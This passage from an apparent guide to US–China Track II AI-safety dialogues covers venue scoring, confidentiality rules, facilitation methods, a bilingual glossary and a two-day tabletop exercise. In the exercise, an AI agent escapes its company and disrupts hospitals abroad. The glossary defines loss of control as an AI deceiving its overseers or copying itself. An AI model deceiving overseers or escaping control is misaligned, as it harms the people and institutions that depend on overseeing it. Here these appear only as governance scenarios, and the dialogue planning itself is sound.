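| Comfort | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Informal contact | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neutrality | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Access to Chinese officials | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Access to other governments | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The organizer then divides ten points among the criteria according to the meeting's purpose, multiplies each criterion's score by its points and adds the results. The highest possible total is 50.

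| Purpose | Points | Singapore | Geneva | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid work among experts | Travel 3, informal contact 3, neutrality 3, comfort 1 | **40** | 37 | 25 |
| Briefing Chinese officials | Chinese officials 5, travel 2, others 1 each | 25 | 28 | **39** |
| Briefing many governments | Other governments 5, travel 2, others 1 each | 35 | **43** | 24 |

In the last two rows, "others" means comfort, informal contact and neutrality.

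Small changes would alter some of these results. If the Chinese participants already had Schengen visas, Geneva's travel score might rise to 4, and Geneva would then tie with Singapore for candid work. If an organizer who wanted to brief Chinese officials moved two points from access to neutrality, Geneva would beat the other two cities by 32 to 31.

A high total also can't make up for a missing participant. If the discussion depends on an engineer who can't get permission to leave China, the organizer should hold the meeting in China or find someone to replace the engineer. If everyone can travel, the group could meet in Singapore and then send two or three members to brief officials in Beijing and Washington. Small visits are easier to arrange than a full meeting. In March 2026, for example, Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum led a delegation to Tsinghua to discuss AI safety with Yao and his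 colleagues.

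## What do confidentiality rules protect?

Before they speak, participants in an unofficial dialogue need to know what the others may repeat. Calling the meeting "confidential" doesn't tell them, because a dialogue can keep four separate secrets:

- *Who said what.* A Chinese engineer might criticize her country's testing rules if nobody outside could connect her with the criticism.
- *Who attended.* An American who hopes for a government job may want no public record of a meeting with Chinese experts.
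- *What the group discussed.* Participants may want to explore a proposal that they would have to reject in public.
- *That the meeting took place.* Publicity could embarrass a host whose government is in the middle of a dispute with the other country.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue mainly keeps the first. Both hosts publicize the series and its topics, and several members talk about it under their own names. The third can matter too. In an NPR report carried by KPBS, Samm Sacks says that people in Track II meetings speak more candidly and don't feel they must reach a consensus that would become public.

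### The Chatham House Rule

The best-known confidentiality rule is the Chatham House Rule. The Royal Institute of International Affairs in London, usually called Chatham House after its building, devised it in 1927 to give speakers anonymity. Under the Rule, participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else present. Any group can adopt the Rule for all or part of a meeting.

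The Rule therefore protects the first two secrets but not the other two. It used to be stricter. *Chatham House Rule*, an archived Wikipedia article, dates its revisions to October 1992 and 2002. The wording used between those revisions, which appears on a Chatham House web page (2001), also barred participants from mentioning that they had heard the information at a meeting of the institute. The older version still circulates, for example on *The Chatham House Rule*, a web page from the Estonian think tank ICDS.

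Two people who have agreed to "the Chatham House Rule" may therefore disagree about whether one of them can write "I heard at a US–China dialogue in Munich that…". Translation adds to the confusion, because Chatham House has translated the Rule into several languages, including Chinese, but treats only the English text as definitive. The two hosts should agree on the wording in both languages before the meeting. Chatham House's *Code of conduct* advises organizers to record in writing which parts of a meeting the Rule covers, and to read it aloud or send it to everyone in advance.

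The ban on identifying "any other participant" also covers the guest list. Only attendees may see it, according to *What does the Chatham House Rule actually mean*, an explanation by the Institute of Directors, a British business association. An organizer who wants to publish the list of delegates therefore needs participants to agree to an exception.

### Stricter and looser rules

The table compares the Rule with some alternatives, starting with the most open.

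| Rule | Who said what | Who attended | What the group discussed | That it met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the record | Open | Usually open | Open | Open |
| Private discussion with a published guest list and recommendations | Secret | Open | Partly open | Open |
| Chatham House Rule | Secret | Secret | Open | Open |
| Chatham House Rule, wording before 2002 | Secret | Secret | Open, but without saying where the information came from | Participants may not cite the meeting |
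| Off the record, as Chatham House defines it | Not for publication | Not for publication | Not for publication | Hosts must decide |
| Nothing leaves the room | Secret | Secret | Secret | Hosts must decide |

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) kept its digital economy dialogue off the record but published both delegation lists and the group's recommendations. Similarly, Brookings publishes a briefing paper for the Forum for Cooperation on AI and describes what participants generally agreed on, such as the need for independent evaluators beyond government AI safety institutes. It keeps individual remarks anonymous.

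Chatham House takes "off the record" to mean that nobody may publish the information, which is stricter than the Chatham House Rule. But Clapperton, a media trainer, warns that journalists often think it means they may publish a remark without naming the source. He recommends saying "confidential" if that is what the host means. A written list of what participants may repeat, and to whom, would be clearer still.

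Under the strictest option, which Azeus Convene's *What is the Chatham House Rule* calls the "Vegas Rule", participants share nothing from the meeting with outsiders. This suits a session about a company's unpublished security incident, but applying it to a whole dialogue would defeat the purpose, since participants couldn't take ideas home to officials. A ban on notes leaves fewer documents to leak, but participants who must report to an employer will write from memory, and the two delegations may remember an agreement differently.

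One meeting can use several confidentiality rules. The hosts might open the speeches to the public, hold the working sessions under the Chatham House Rule, and ask participants not to repeat anything from a session on a recent incident. The facilitator should announce each change, because participants may assume the morning's rule still applies after lunch.

### What the Rule cannot do

The Chatham House Rule has no legal force. Chatham House can expel a member who breaks it or refuse to invite a guest again, but it takes no responsibility for breaches at other organizations' events. In 2001 Chatham House acknowledged that not every organization using the Rule had sanctions, and that without them the Rule's success depended on people seeing it as "morally binding". The usual sanction in a dialogue would be exclusion from the next round. That may deter someone who values the series, but it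 means little to a participant who is about to retire or whose government has ordered him to report.

A non-disclosure agreement would at least be a contract, but a court case over it between an American host and a Chinese participant would be slow and would make public much of what the agreement was supposed to hide.

Participants who promise the hosts confidentiality still have duties to their employers and states. Under the Rule, a Chinese scholar may tell his institute what the group discussed, but not who said it. If the institute demands names, he must either break the Rule or disobey his employer. American participants can face the same conflict when they have to report foreign contacts. Guest and colleagues think organizers neither can nor should hide participants' identities from governments. The hosts should ask participants beforehand what reports they must write, and tell the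 whole group that some members have to file them.

The Chatham House Rule also does not protect companies from competition law, which may matter when rival AI developers discuss limits on their products. Chatham House says it did not design the Rule to conflict with that law, and suggests seeking legal advice in the rare cases where the question arises.

### When a remark identifies its speaker

A participant can expose a source without naming anyone. Cognito's *Off the record or not* gives the example of a speaker who cites the Rule and then announces that "we at ABC Software company" have been cutting prices. Anyone who repeats the information probably identifies its source.

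Describing the speaker causes the same problem. Suppose 40 people attend a session on testing AI models. Ten are Chinese, three of those work for companies, and one of the three works on model evaluation. An American later writes about something that person said.

| How the American describes the speaker | People who fit | Chance that a random guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| "A participant" | 40 | 2.5% |
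| "A Chinese participant" | 10 | 10% |
| "A Chinese participant from a company" | 3 | 33% |
| "A Chinese company employee who works on model evaluation" | 1 | 100% |

The third description arguably breaks the Rule, since working for a company is an affiliation, but the writer might think it acceptable because he has not named the company. Separate accounts can also help identify a speaker when read together. If one participant mentions "a Chinese expert" and another attributes the same remark to "someone from industry", a person who reads both can narrow the speaker down to three people.

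Participants are even easier to identify in small groups. If the 40 people split into five groups of eight, each with two Chinese members, "a Chinese participant in the second group" could only be one of two people.

Most outsiders would need the guest list to work out who the speaker was. But the people with the most power over her may already have it, because her employer and perhaps her government approved the trip. If they read that "a Chinese participant" criticized Chinese policy, and ten Chinese participants attended, they can question all ten. The hosts could therefore ask participants to avoid any description that fits fewer than ten people. That number is arbitrary, and for a remark likely to cause serious trouble at home, even ten is too few and "a participant" is safer.

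A former US official told DefenseScoop that, during a discussion of error rates in the military series that met in Thailand, "a Chinese official" suggested a safety level of 75 percent. The Americans asked whether he would accept a 25 percent risk of an accident, and he asked in return whether that meant one dead American. The former official thought the question might have been a joke. It's unclear from the article which confidentiality rule the group used, so this account may not have broken one. But everyone in the room could probably recognize the speaker, and his remark is now public, even if he meant it as a joke.

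### The Geneva meetings of 2023

On 11 January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that Western AI companies had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic attended from the United States and Cohere from Canada. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. Asia Business Daily's summary of the disclosures, *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, reports that the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. According to DailyAI, Google DeepMind was briefed on the talks but did not attend.

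The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization that works on Middle East conflicts, convened the talks. The participants discussed areas for technical cooperation, along with policy proposals connected with that year's UN Security Council meeting on AI and the British AI summit. Ngày Nay, a Vietnamese outlet, reports that they also planned further talks on how to make AI systems follow each society's laws and values.

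Governments knew about the meetings, although the public did not. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, one participant told the Financial Times that the organizers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials beforehand. The disclosure may not have been a leak in the usual sense, and some participants may have decided that publicity would help. The newspaper cited several people with knowledge of the talks, and Salman Shaikh, who convened them, explained their aim on the record.

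The report revealed that the meetings had taken place, which organizations had attended and roughly what they had discussed. The accounts in Asia Business Daily, Il Sole 24 Ore and DailyAI don't name individual participants or attribute any remark to a company. The Chatham House Rule would have protected much the same information, although naming three companies makes it much easier for anyone who knows their policy staff to guess who attended.

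The known consequences of the disclosure were mild. China's embassy in London told the newspaper that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance. There seem to be no reports that a company withdrew or a participant lost a job because of it, though private damage would be hard to detect. It is unclear whether the publicity affected the planned talks.

But the secrecy shaped the coverage. *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (Cohen, 2024), a report in the conservative Virginia Star, called Tsinghua "CCP-backed" and the discussions "covert". Critics might have attacked the talks anyway, but a two-sentence announcement from the organizers, without names, would have made it harder to present the meetings' existence as a discovery.

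### The case for letting journalists in

Paul Berg thought that inviting journalists to Asilomar, the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA, had made its recommendations more legitimate. Guest and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Katja Grace in which Berg says the journalists' presence kept the public from seeing the conference as "a secretive meeting of scientists" whose conclusions everyone had to accept. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad later adopted recommendations from the conference.

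Berg was judging his own conference, and the fact that its advice was adopted doesn't show that the journalists' presence was decisive. Asilomar is also weak evidence about talks between rivals, since few of its participants came from rival states. A Chinese scientist who criticized government policy in front of an American reporter could risk much more than the embarrassment a biologist risked by disagreeing with a colleague in front of the press.

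Guest and colleagues suspect that legitimacy usually matters less than candor, but they suggest considering Berg's approach if a dialogue needs wide public acceptance. They concede that confidentiality reduces accountability. But they argue that, besides protecting speakers, it may lead people to judge an anonymous proposal on its merits when they would have rejected it as an American or a Chinese idea.

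How open a group should be depends on what it plans to do with its results. Experts who are only comparing definitions impose nothing on anyone and can reasonably work in private. If they ask governments to restrict AI development, the public has a better claim to know who they are, who paid for the meeting and why they reached their conclusions. The hosts could keep the sessions closed and answer reporters' questions after the last one. An embargo like the one the Thailand participants requested to "protect the process" would let reporters prepare without disturbing the talks.

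### Naming only some participants

Guest and colleagues suggest a compromise in which organizers name the participants who would benefit from publicity, leave out those it might harm, and tell the public that the list is incomplete. For example, organizers could name a famous scientist, who gives the meeting credibility and can withstand criticism, but omit a junior employee at a Chinese company, who would add little to a press release and may suffer serious consequences for appearing in it.

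People can also choose to identify themselves. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Steven Kelly and Mark Beall describe their own "quiet preparatory work" in Shanghai and Beijing on loss of control of AI. Readers can judge their account knowing that Kelly is a retired FBI agent and former White House official, and that Beall once directed AI strategy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Each participant should be free to identify themselves, as long as they don't identify anyone else.

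An incomplete list of participants can expose the people it leaves out. If the organizer names nine of ten Chinese participants, anyone who knows the usual Chinese experts may guess the tenth, and will wonder why that person wanted to stay anonymous. Naming two or three people from each side and describing the rest as "scientists and policy experts" is safer. Those who are named also take a risk, because readers may attribute any controversial idea from the meeting to them. The organizer should ask all participants privately before the meeting whether they agree to be named, treat silence as a refusal, and show them the exact text before publication.

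### Recordings, notes and shared documents

*Chatham House Rule*, a guide that the Washington think tank Resources for the Future wrote for its own events, forbids recording confidential meetings except to help with note-taking. The notes, whether taken by a person or an AI tool, omit speakers' names and affiliations, and the think tank shares them only with participants who ask. It also limits how widely it emails speaker lists and agendas, since recipients can forward them.

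The exception for note-taking is too generous for a dialogue between rivals. An AI note-taker usually needs audio, and a recording contains the voices that the finished notes leave out. The tool may also label each speaker automatically and store the file with a company in one of the two countries. It would be better for each host to appoint one human note-taker. The two note-takers would combine their notes into a single summary without names, check it with the group, and destroy the original notes on an agreed date.

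Phones should stay outside the sessions where people need the most protection, and the rule should apply to former ministers as well as students. This prevents casual recording, though it won't stop a determined intelligence service. Interpreters need the same instructions as participants, and the technician should switch off any recording function in the interpreting equipment. The hosts should ask before taking a group photograph. Anyone who registers for one of Chatham House's own events consents to appear in official photographs, which would be a poor default for a meeting with a secret guest list.

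Shared documents can reveal their authors even when the text doesn't name them. A file may store the name of whoever created it, and an online draft may show who wrote each comment. During drafting, participants could send changes to the two note-takers, who would enter them in a clean copy. The circulated version should have no comments or editing history.

### What to do after a leak

Chatham House's complaints procedure is a useful starting point. At least two senior staff review the case and first look for a quick remedy, such as a written apology or clearing up a misunderstanding. They involve other people only if those people need to know. More serious cases can lead to a warning letter, suspension or a permanent ban. The institute aims to finish the first review within two weeks, and a member who loses membership can appeal. A dialogue has two hosts, and usually no one has authority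 over both delegations, so the hosts need to agree on a procedure before the first meeting.

After a leak, the hosts should first call the person it may have exposed, who may need to warn an employer or family before reporters start calling. That person should also have a say in the public response. Usually the hosts should confirm only what is already public and decline to discuss individual remarks, using the same wording in both languages.

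Hosts should also ask participants not to deny making a particular remark. If a newspaper quotes "a Chinese company employee" from a session attended by three such employees, and two of them deny saying it, they have identified the third. Correcting a misquotation is also risky, because it implies that the rest of the quotation is accurate. If an error could cause serious harm, the hosts can publish the group's agreed summary of the topic without mentioning the remark.

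The hosts should wait until then to ask how the information got out. If someone carelessly forwarded an email, the hosts should improve how documents are handled. Anyone who deliberately named a colleague should lose their place, whichever delegation they belong to. If a government forced a participant to give names, excluding that person would punish someone who may have had no choice. The hosts would do better to warn the other participants and drop the most sensitive subjects until they know what else that government expects its participants to report.

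## How is a session run so that rivals work on a problem together?

Participants from rival states can easily spend a meeting defending their governments. The best-known method for avoiding this is the problem-solving workshop, a small, private meeting in which a facilitator helps members of opposed groups analyze a conflict together instead of bargaining over it. Its inventors designed it for wars and ethnic conflicts, so the organizer of an AI dialogue has to decide which parts to keep.

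### The problem-solving workshop

In John Burton's version, which he called "controlled communication", the academics who ran the meeting controlled how the two sides talked to each other but left the conclusions to them. Burton believed that people in deep conflicts pursue needs they cannot bargain away, such as security, identity and recognition. According to Demirdöğen (2011), in *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution*, he expected the sides to find acceptable outcomes once each understood how the other saw the conflict, what alternatives existed and what it was losing through its own current policies.

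Burton wanted participants to find a solution and take it to the decision-makers who had chosen them. In his Israeli–Palestinian workshops, Herbert Kelman, who learned the method from Burton, had the more modest aim of changing how influential people saw the conflict. Kelman's *Applying a Human Needs Perspective to the Practice of Conflict Resolution* (1990) describes how he used Burton's ideas about needs in that conflict.

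A typical Kelman workshop had three to six people from each side and lasted about two and a half days. The facilitators, mostly academics who knew the region, first briefed each group separately on what to expect. The discussion then followed a set order:

1. *Concerns.* Each side explains what it needs and fears, while the other listens and asks questions.
2. *Solutions.* The participants look for ideas that would meet both sets of concerns.
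3. *Constraints.* They discuss what would stop people at home from accepting these ideas, and how each side could help the other overcome those obstacles.

The order matters because people who make proposals first tend to defend them, and people who start with political obstacles may reject an idea before anyone has explained it. The ground rules support this approach. Participants try to understand the other side instead of blaming it, nobody has to reach an agreement, and the facilitators do not offer their own solutions.

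The participants don't have to like one another. In *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*, Kelman describes the goal as "working trust", a practical confidence that the other side has its own reasons for wanting peace. In an AI dialogue, this would mean an American trusting that a Chinese engineer also wants to prevent an accident, whatever the engineer thinks of US policy.

### What a facilitator contributes

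Kelman and Cohen, in *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, describe a meeting in which the setting, agenda, rules and facilitators' comments all encourage participants to analyze the conflict. The facilitators make three kinds of comment:

- *Theory* gives participants an idea they can apply to their own situation. One example is the "mirror image", in which each side sees itself as innocent and the other as aggressive.
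- *Observations on content* draw attention to something in the discussion, such as an unnoticed agreement or two meanings of the same word.
- *Observations on process* concern how people are behaving. If every American answer begins with a defense of Washington, the facilitator might ask whether officials from the two countries talk to each other in the same way.

Peter Jones gives an example of two groups that each thought only its own politics was messy. People who believe this may excuse their own government's contradictions as infighting but treat the other government's as part of a plan. A facilitator can point out that both groups make the same assumption and ask each to describe a policy dispute at home.

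Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States* (2025) records a similar exchange about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most kinds of thinking. Ryan Hass said his Chinese colleagues seemed more skeptical about when, or whether, AGI would arrive. Dong Ting of CISS attributed the difference partly to philosophical traditions and partly to Chinese start-ups' need to earn money quickly. Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead to AGI, but Xiao Qian said Chinese experts disagreed fiercely among themselves about this.

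Jacquelyn Schneider, the wargaming specialist on the American team, then suggested it would be more useful to ask when leaders will believe a system is AGI and let it make decisions for them. She said the danger of war depends more on that than on whether the system really is AGI. Nobody in the discussion could settle when AGI would arrive, but experts from both countries could study what would persuade a commander to trust a machine. Schneider was a panelist at a public event, but a facilitator could make the same kind of comment in a closed session.

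Guest and colleagues also want facilitators to supply technical findings that some participants may not know. Few people are expert in both AI and leading group discussions, so an organizer may need two facilitators. Facilitators should avoid seeming to judge anyone's views, since participants who feel judged may stop saying what they think.

### What carries over to AI safety

Kelman designed his method for people whose national identities were part of the conflict. Many Israelis and Palestinians denied that the other group was a real people with a right to a state, and he thought lasting reconciliation required both sides to give up that denial. American and Chinese computer scientists have no comparable dispute. They may have read the same papers and can start with a technical question they both want to answer. Guest and colleagues call this approach "collaborative truth-seeking" and recommend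 it over negotiation.

Nadim Rouhana ran workshops with Kelman and wrote a chapter in the same volume as Saunders and colleagues. He distinguishes three levels of discussion: participants' own feelings and past injuries, their stereotypes and how they treat one another, and the political relationship between their societies. He notes that people who came for political analysis may resent being asked for something more personal. AI experts would probably react the same way, so a facilitator should comment on their behavior only when it gets in the way of the work.

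The small groups, separate briefings and early discussion of concerns are all useful in dialogues about AI. Military dialogues may need more of Kelman's method than scientific ones, because retired officers have spent years planning for war with the other side. Scientists, by contrast, share a technical language that can hide disagreements, because two people may use the same term without realizing they mean different things by it.

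The evidence for these methods is thin. In 2000, Rouhana complained that "problem-solving workshop" had become a label for very different activities, and that published accounts gave too little detail about what facilitators did for others to repeat it. Most practitioners did not specify what they expected to change in the wider conflict. He called for research comparing different approaches, and warned that practitioners tend to overestimate their own influence.

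Organizers of AI dialogues do not seem to have published comparisons of different session formats, such as sessions with and without scenarios, or with large and small groups. They could run a simple test in which each participant writes a short account of the other side's position before and after a session, and members of that side mark its accuracy without knowing who wrote it or when. Higher marks for the later accounts would suggest that participants had learned something, but wouldn't show which part of the session had helped.

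### Scenarios in invented countries

Scenarios let people discuss a dangerous event without accusing each other of causing it. According to DefenseScoop, the Thailand group role-played an incident between "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land" in which an algorithm's mistake killed a pilot.

The players could see for themselves that general principles would not prove the killing was an accident. But the Americans designed the exercise partly to make that point, and the claim that it changed Chinese minds comes from one of those Americans. The Chinese participants might have learned something different, or designed a different scenario if asked.

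The Brookings–CISS group reduced this problem by having the two sides take turns writing scenarios. Schneider told Brookings that the first ones were simple hypotheticals, though they already included nuclear weapons. When the group later met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams. She wrote her scenarios so that readers couldn't tell which country was which, and made the central event an accident that neither side wanted.

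Writing the scenarios was useful in itself, because each team had to decide which dangers it most wanted to discuss. Schneider says the differences between the American and Chinese scenarios revealed what each side feared. On the Chinese side, Lu says the exercises helped him understand how AI could speed up the flow of information in a war while adding uncertainty that might make the war escalate. Both spoke at an event hosted by one of the dialogue's organizers, where harsh criticism was unlikely.

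Scenarios with invented countries can miss important differences between the real ones. Schneider notes that the United States has published more of its policy on military AI than China has. If both imaginary governments publish their testing rules, the scenario leaves out a problem the real governments would face. After the exercise, the facilitator should ask what would have happened differently in Washington and in Beijing.

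### From a quarrel to a calculation

The Thailand group also argued over a 75 percent safety level, which the Americans took to mean a 25 percent risk of an accident. It could have meant, for example, that a weapon passed 75 percent of its tests, or that it hit the intended target 75 percent of the time and most misses harmed nobody. A facilitator could have stopped the argument by asking what the number measured.

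Participants could then have worked out the consequences together. If each use of a weapon carries the same independent accident risk *p*, the chance of at least one accident in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Accident risk per use | Chance of an accident in 10 uses | Chance in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

Even if a weapon had only a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident per use, an army that used it a thousand times would probably have at least one. The real risk would vary with weather, enemy deception and other factors, but the calculation gives both sides something to examine other than each other's motives. The facilitator would still have to respond to the remark about a dead American, perhaps by asking both sides what risk they would accept if their own pilots were in the air.

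In a more ambitious joint task, the same group tried to write standards for how each country investigates accidents with its own weapons. A former US official told DefenseScoop that China was unlikely to let American investigators examine one of its weapons, and that the United States would probably refuse Chinese investigators too. The standards would instead help each country trust that the other's investigators had found the cause, and that the weapon would stay out of service until engineers had fixed it.

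### How two teams made a glossary

The Brookings–CISS glossary is the best-documented joint task in an AI dialogue. It consists of two parallel glossaries, one by each team, although some participants describe it as a common one. The teams first had to agree on what to define, so they discussed the framework and the list of entries at the terminology working group's first meeting, by video on 10 August 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the First Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023).

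Each team then wrote its own definitions, using government publications where it could. The Americans relied heavily on Pentagon documents. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (Tsinghua CISS, 2024) draws on sources including the Chinese military's dictionary, national technical standards and a Chinese paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons. When the teams compared their drafts, they asked why their definitions differed. Dong says in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), "It's about understanding why we define things differently."

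They later used the same method for AI risks. At the Munich meeting in February 2025, the two sides exchanged 20 terms, and each then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Chinese definition of "loss of control" in the table comes from Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

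| Term | American team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator is able to override it | Divided into "acceptable" weapons, which humans can always control, and "unacceptable" ones, which have at least five listed features |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and are trained to use a properly tested weapon | Humans confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target; the team notes that this is not an official military term |
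| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself | A system does not follow human goals or humans cannot supervise it effectively; also covers AI that gives extremists knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons |

The two sides' different definitions of autonomous weapons could cause a serious misunderstanding. Under the Chinese definition, a weapon is "unacceptable" only if it is lethal, acts without any human control, cannot be stopped once activated, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that people cannot predict. A drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off would be an autonomous weapon to the Americans, but not an "unacceptable" one under the Chinese definition. Both sides could therefore support a ban on "unacceptable autonomous weapons" and still disagree about whether it covered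 that drone.

Jack Shanahan ran into this problem in the Thailand series. He told DefenseScoop that the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions.

Publishing two glossaries meant that neither team had to accept a vague compromise, but anyone who wants to know what a term means to both sides has to compare two documents. Xiao hoped the parallel versions could be a first step towards a joint AI glossary. She told Brookings that the group was encouraged by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who agreed on a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks.

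### What interpreters need

Translation can blur the difference between safety and security even when speakers are careful, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either. It is translated as "safety" in China's AI Safety Governance Framework but as "security" in the Center for International Security and Strategy. An American who asks whether a model is safe may be asking whether it could cause an accident, while the Chinese answer may be about protection from hackers. The interpreter needs permission to interrupt and ask which meaning is intended.

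Some terms have no exact equivalent in the other language. The Chinese team found that "command relationship" was the closest Chinese term to "chain of command", and "decision-making" the closest to "decision point". Shanahan says the Chinese word for what Americans called a "system" might translate as "platform". That could matter in an accident investigation, because "platform" may mean only the aircraft, while "system" could include its software, operators and communications.

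The hosts should send interpreters the agenda, talks, scenarios and glossaries at least a week ahead, then arrange a call between the interpreters and an engineer from each side. During the session, speakers should pause often and spell out abbreviations. Simultaneous interpreters need a partner to take over at regular intervals because the work is exhausting.

Consecutive interpretation, in which the speaker stops while the interpreter translates each passage, roughly doubles the time a remark takes. Thirty people who share 90 minutes have three minutes each in one language, but a minute and a half with consecutive interpretation. In a group of ten, each person would have four and a half minutes. Small groups give people time to explain themselves, but each group needs its own interpreters.

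Speech software is a poor substitute for a professional. The automated transcript of the Brookings event has "humor in the loop" where the speaker almost certainly said "human in the loop", a phrase for human control over an AI system. It also has a question about an arms race for "air superiority", where the questioner presumably meant AI. A listener could easily have believed the second mistake because the discussion was about military technology.

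### Set speeches, rank and deadlock

Set speeches waste time because listeners usually know the official positions already. In the first rounds of the Brookings–CISS dialogue, each side sent the other memos beforehand. Chris Meserole thinks the most useful memos explained how AI systems could fail. He feared that if each country thought the other didn't understand these failures, both would feel pressure to cut corners on safety. The memos gave each side reason to think the other did understand them.

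Once everyone has read the memos, the session can start with questions. The facilitator could ask an American to summarize the Chinese memo, then ask the people who wrote it what the summary missed. Someone who has prepared a speech can circulate it or give it at dinner. Scenarios also help, because a participant who has to decide what to do about a damaged power grid can't just repeat a policy statement.

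Deference to rank is harder to notice. If a former minister speaks first, younger colleagues may agree with her even when they know more about the subject. Before anyone speaks, the facilitator can collect unsigned written answers from everyone and read them out. Senior people should speak last in the working sessions. The hosts should explain this to them privately beforehand, since a retired general who learns of it in front of his colleagues may feel insulted.

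When the main group reaches a deadlock, Guest and colleagues suggest splitting it into working groups. The facilitator should first identify the kind of disagreement. If participants disagree about a fact, a few engineers may be able to agree on a test that would settle it. If they mean different things by the same word, they can write two definitions. If their values or national interests conflict, more discussion may only make them repeat themselves, so the note-takers should record both positions before the group moves on.

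Informal time can help with all three problems. Meserole credits dinners and side conversations with building personal relationships that kept the dialogue going when the pandemic moved it online. In Edy Kaufman's workshop design, described in *Toward Innovative Solutions*, participants spend several days learning to solve problems together before they discuss their own conflict, and the consensus exercises come on the sixth day. Few AI experts could spare that much time, but a group could spend an hour on a practice case, such as a fault in a self-driving car, before turning to a subject that divides their countries.

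### An illustration: two days on an incident that crosses borders

The following invented timetable is for 15 participants from each side who want to decide what governments should tell each other in the first 72 hours after an AI system escapes. For group work, they split into three groups of ten, each with five people per side, which is within Kelman's range.

In the scenario, an AI agent escapes from a company in a country called Alder and disrupts hospital computers in a country called Birch. The facilitators reveal the facts in stages.

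| Time | Day 1: concerns and the scenario |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The facilitators read the ground rules in both languages. Participants compare definitions of "loss of control", "incident" and "containment". |
| 9:30 | Each delegation summarizes the other's memo on what it fears most from such an incident, then corrects the summary of its own. |
| 10:30 | Break |
| 11:00 | *Scenario, hour 2.* Hospitals in Birch lose access to patient records. Mixed groups play Birch's government and decide whether this is a fault, a crime or an attack. |
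| 12:30 | Lunch |
| 2:00 | *Scenario, hour 12.* The company in Alder discovers that its agent is missing. The groups now play Alder's government and draft a first message to Birch. |
| 3:30 | Break |
| 4:00 | The groups compare their messages and list the facts that only some of them included. |
| 5:00 | The facilitators ask what would have happened differently in Washington and Beijing. |
| 7:00 | Dinner, with no speeches |

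| Time | Day 2: solutions and constraints |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Each delegation separately lists ten facts it would want from the other country. The delegations exchange lists, and each cuts the other's to the five facts it thinks a government could realistically send. |
| 10:30 | Break |
| 11:00 | New mixed groups work on one task each: engineers on which facts help contain the agent, testers on how to tell an escaped agent from a human hacker, and former officials on who should send the message. |
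| 12:30 | Lunch |
| 2:00 | Each side explains what might stop its own government from sending the message, such as secrecy laws or fear of blame. |
| 3:00 | Mixed groups look for ways around these obstacles. |
| 4:00 | Break |
| 4:30 | The note-takers read out a summary of agreements, disagreements and unanswered questions. Participants correct it. |
| 5:30 | Close |

Comparing definitions on the first morning could prevent a misunderstanding later. Suppose the group proposed that governments report every "loss of control". Under the Chinese definition, that might include a terrorist getting weapons instructions from an ordinary chatbot. The Americans would probably call this misuse, because people could still direct and oversee the chatbot. The group could avoid the problem by naming the specific events it wants governments to report.

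The most likely deadlock would come on the second morning. The American delegation might ask for the name of the company whose agent escaped, and the Chinese delegation might cross it out because a named company could face sanctions or lawsuits. The facilitator would ask the engineers whether Birch's hospitals need the name in the first 12 hours. The engineers might answer that the hospitals first need to know how the agent enters computers, how to recognize it and how to shut it down. The group could then put those facts in the first message and leave the company's name for a later one, or record that the two sides disagree about ever sending it.

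## How is a joint statement drafted so that both sides can sign it?

A dialogue doesn't need a joint statement, but issuing one shows governments that experts in both countries share a concern, which neither group could show alone. However, drafting one may lead participants to stop examining a problem and start bargaining over words. Samm Sacks values Track II meetings partly because participants don't have to reach a public consensus.

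Drafting also takes a large share of a short meeting. Participants in IDAIS's third dialogue, in Venice, spent the first half of it on their statement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. This was probably worthwhile, because they wanted a text to show policymakers. A group that meets mainly to learn how the other side thinks would gain less from drafting a statement.

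The hosts should decide before the meeting whether they want a joint statement and tell the participants, who may speak more carefully if their remarks could end up in it. The hosts should not promise the press a statement, because the most stubborn participant could then demand concessions in return for signing.

### Four forms of public text

AI dialogues have published their results in four main forms. Scientists at IDAIS signed short statements, such as the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the Beijing meeting. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) attaches delegation lists to its recommendations. The two teams in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published separate accounts in April 2024, one by Hass and Kahl for Brookings and the other in Tsinghua CISS's *The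 China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). The hosts of the China–Europe series wrote a summary, Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026).

None of these texts binds anyone legally, but they differ in whose reputation stands behind the words.

| Form | Who answers for the text | Who is named | How it records disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
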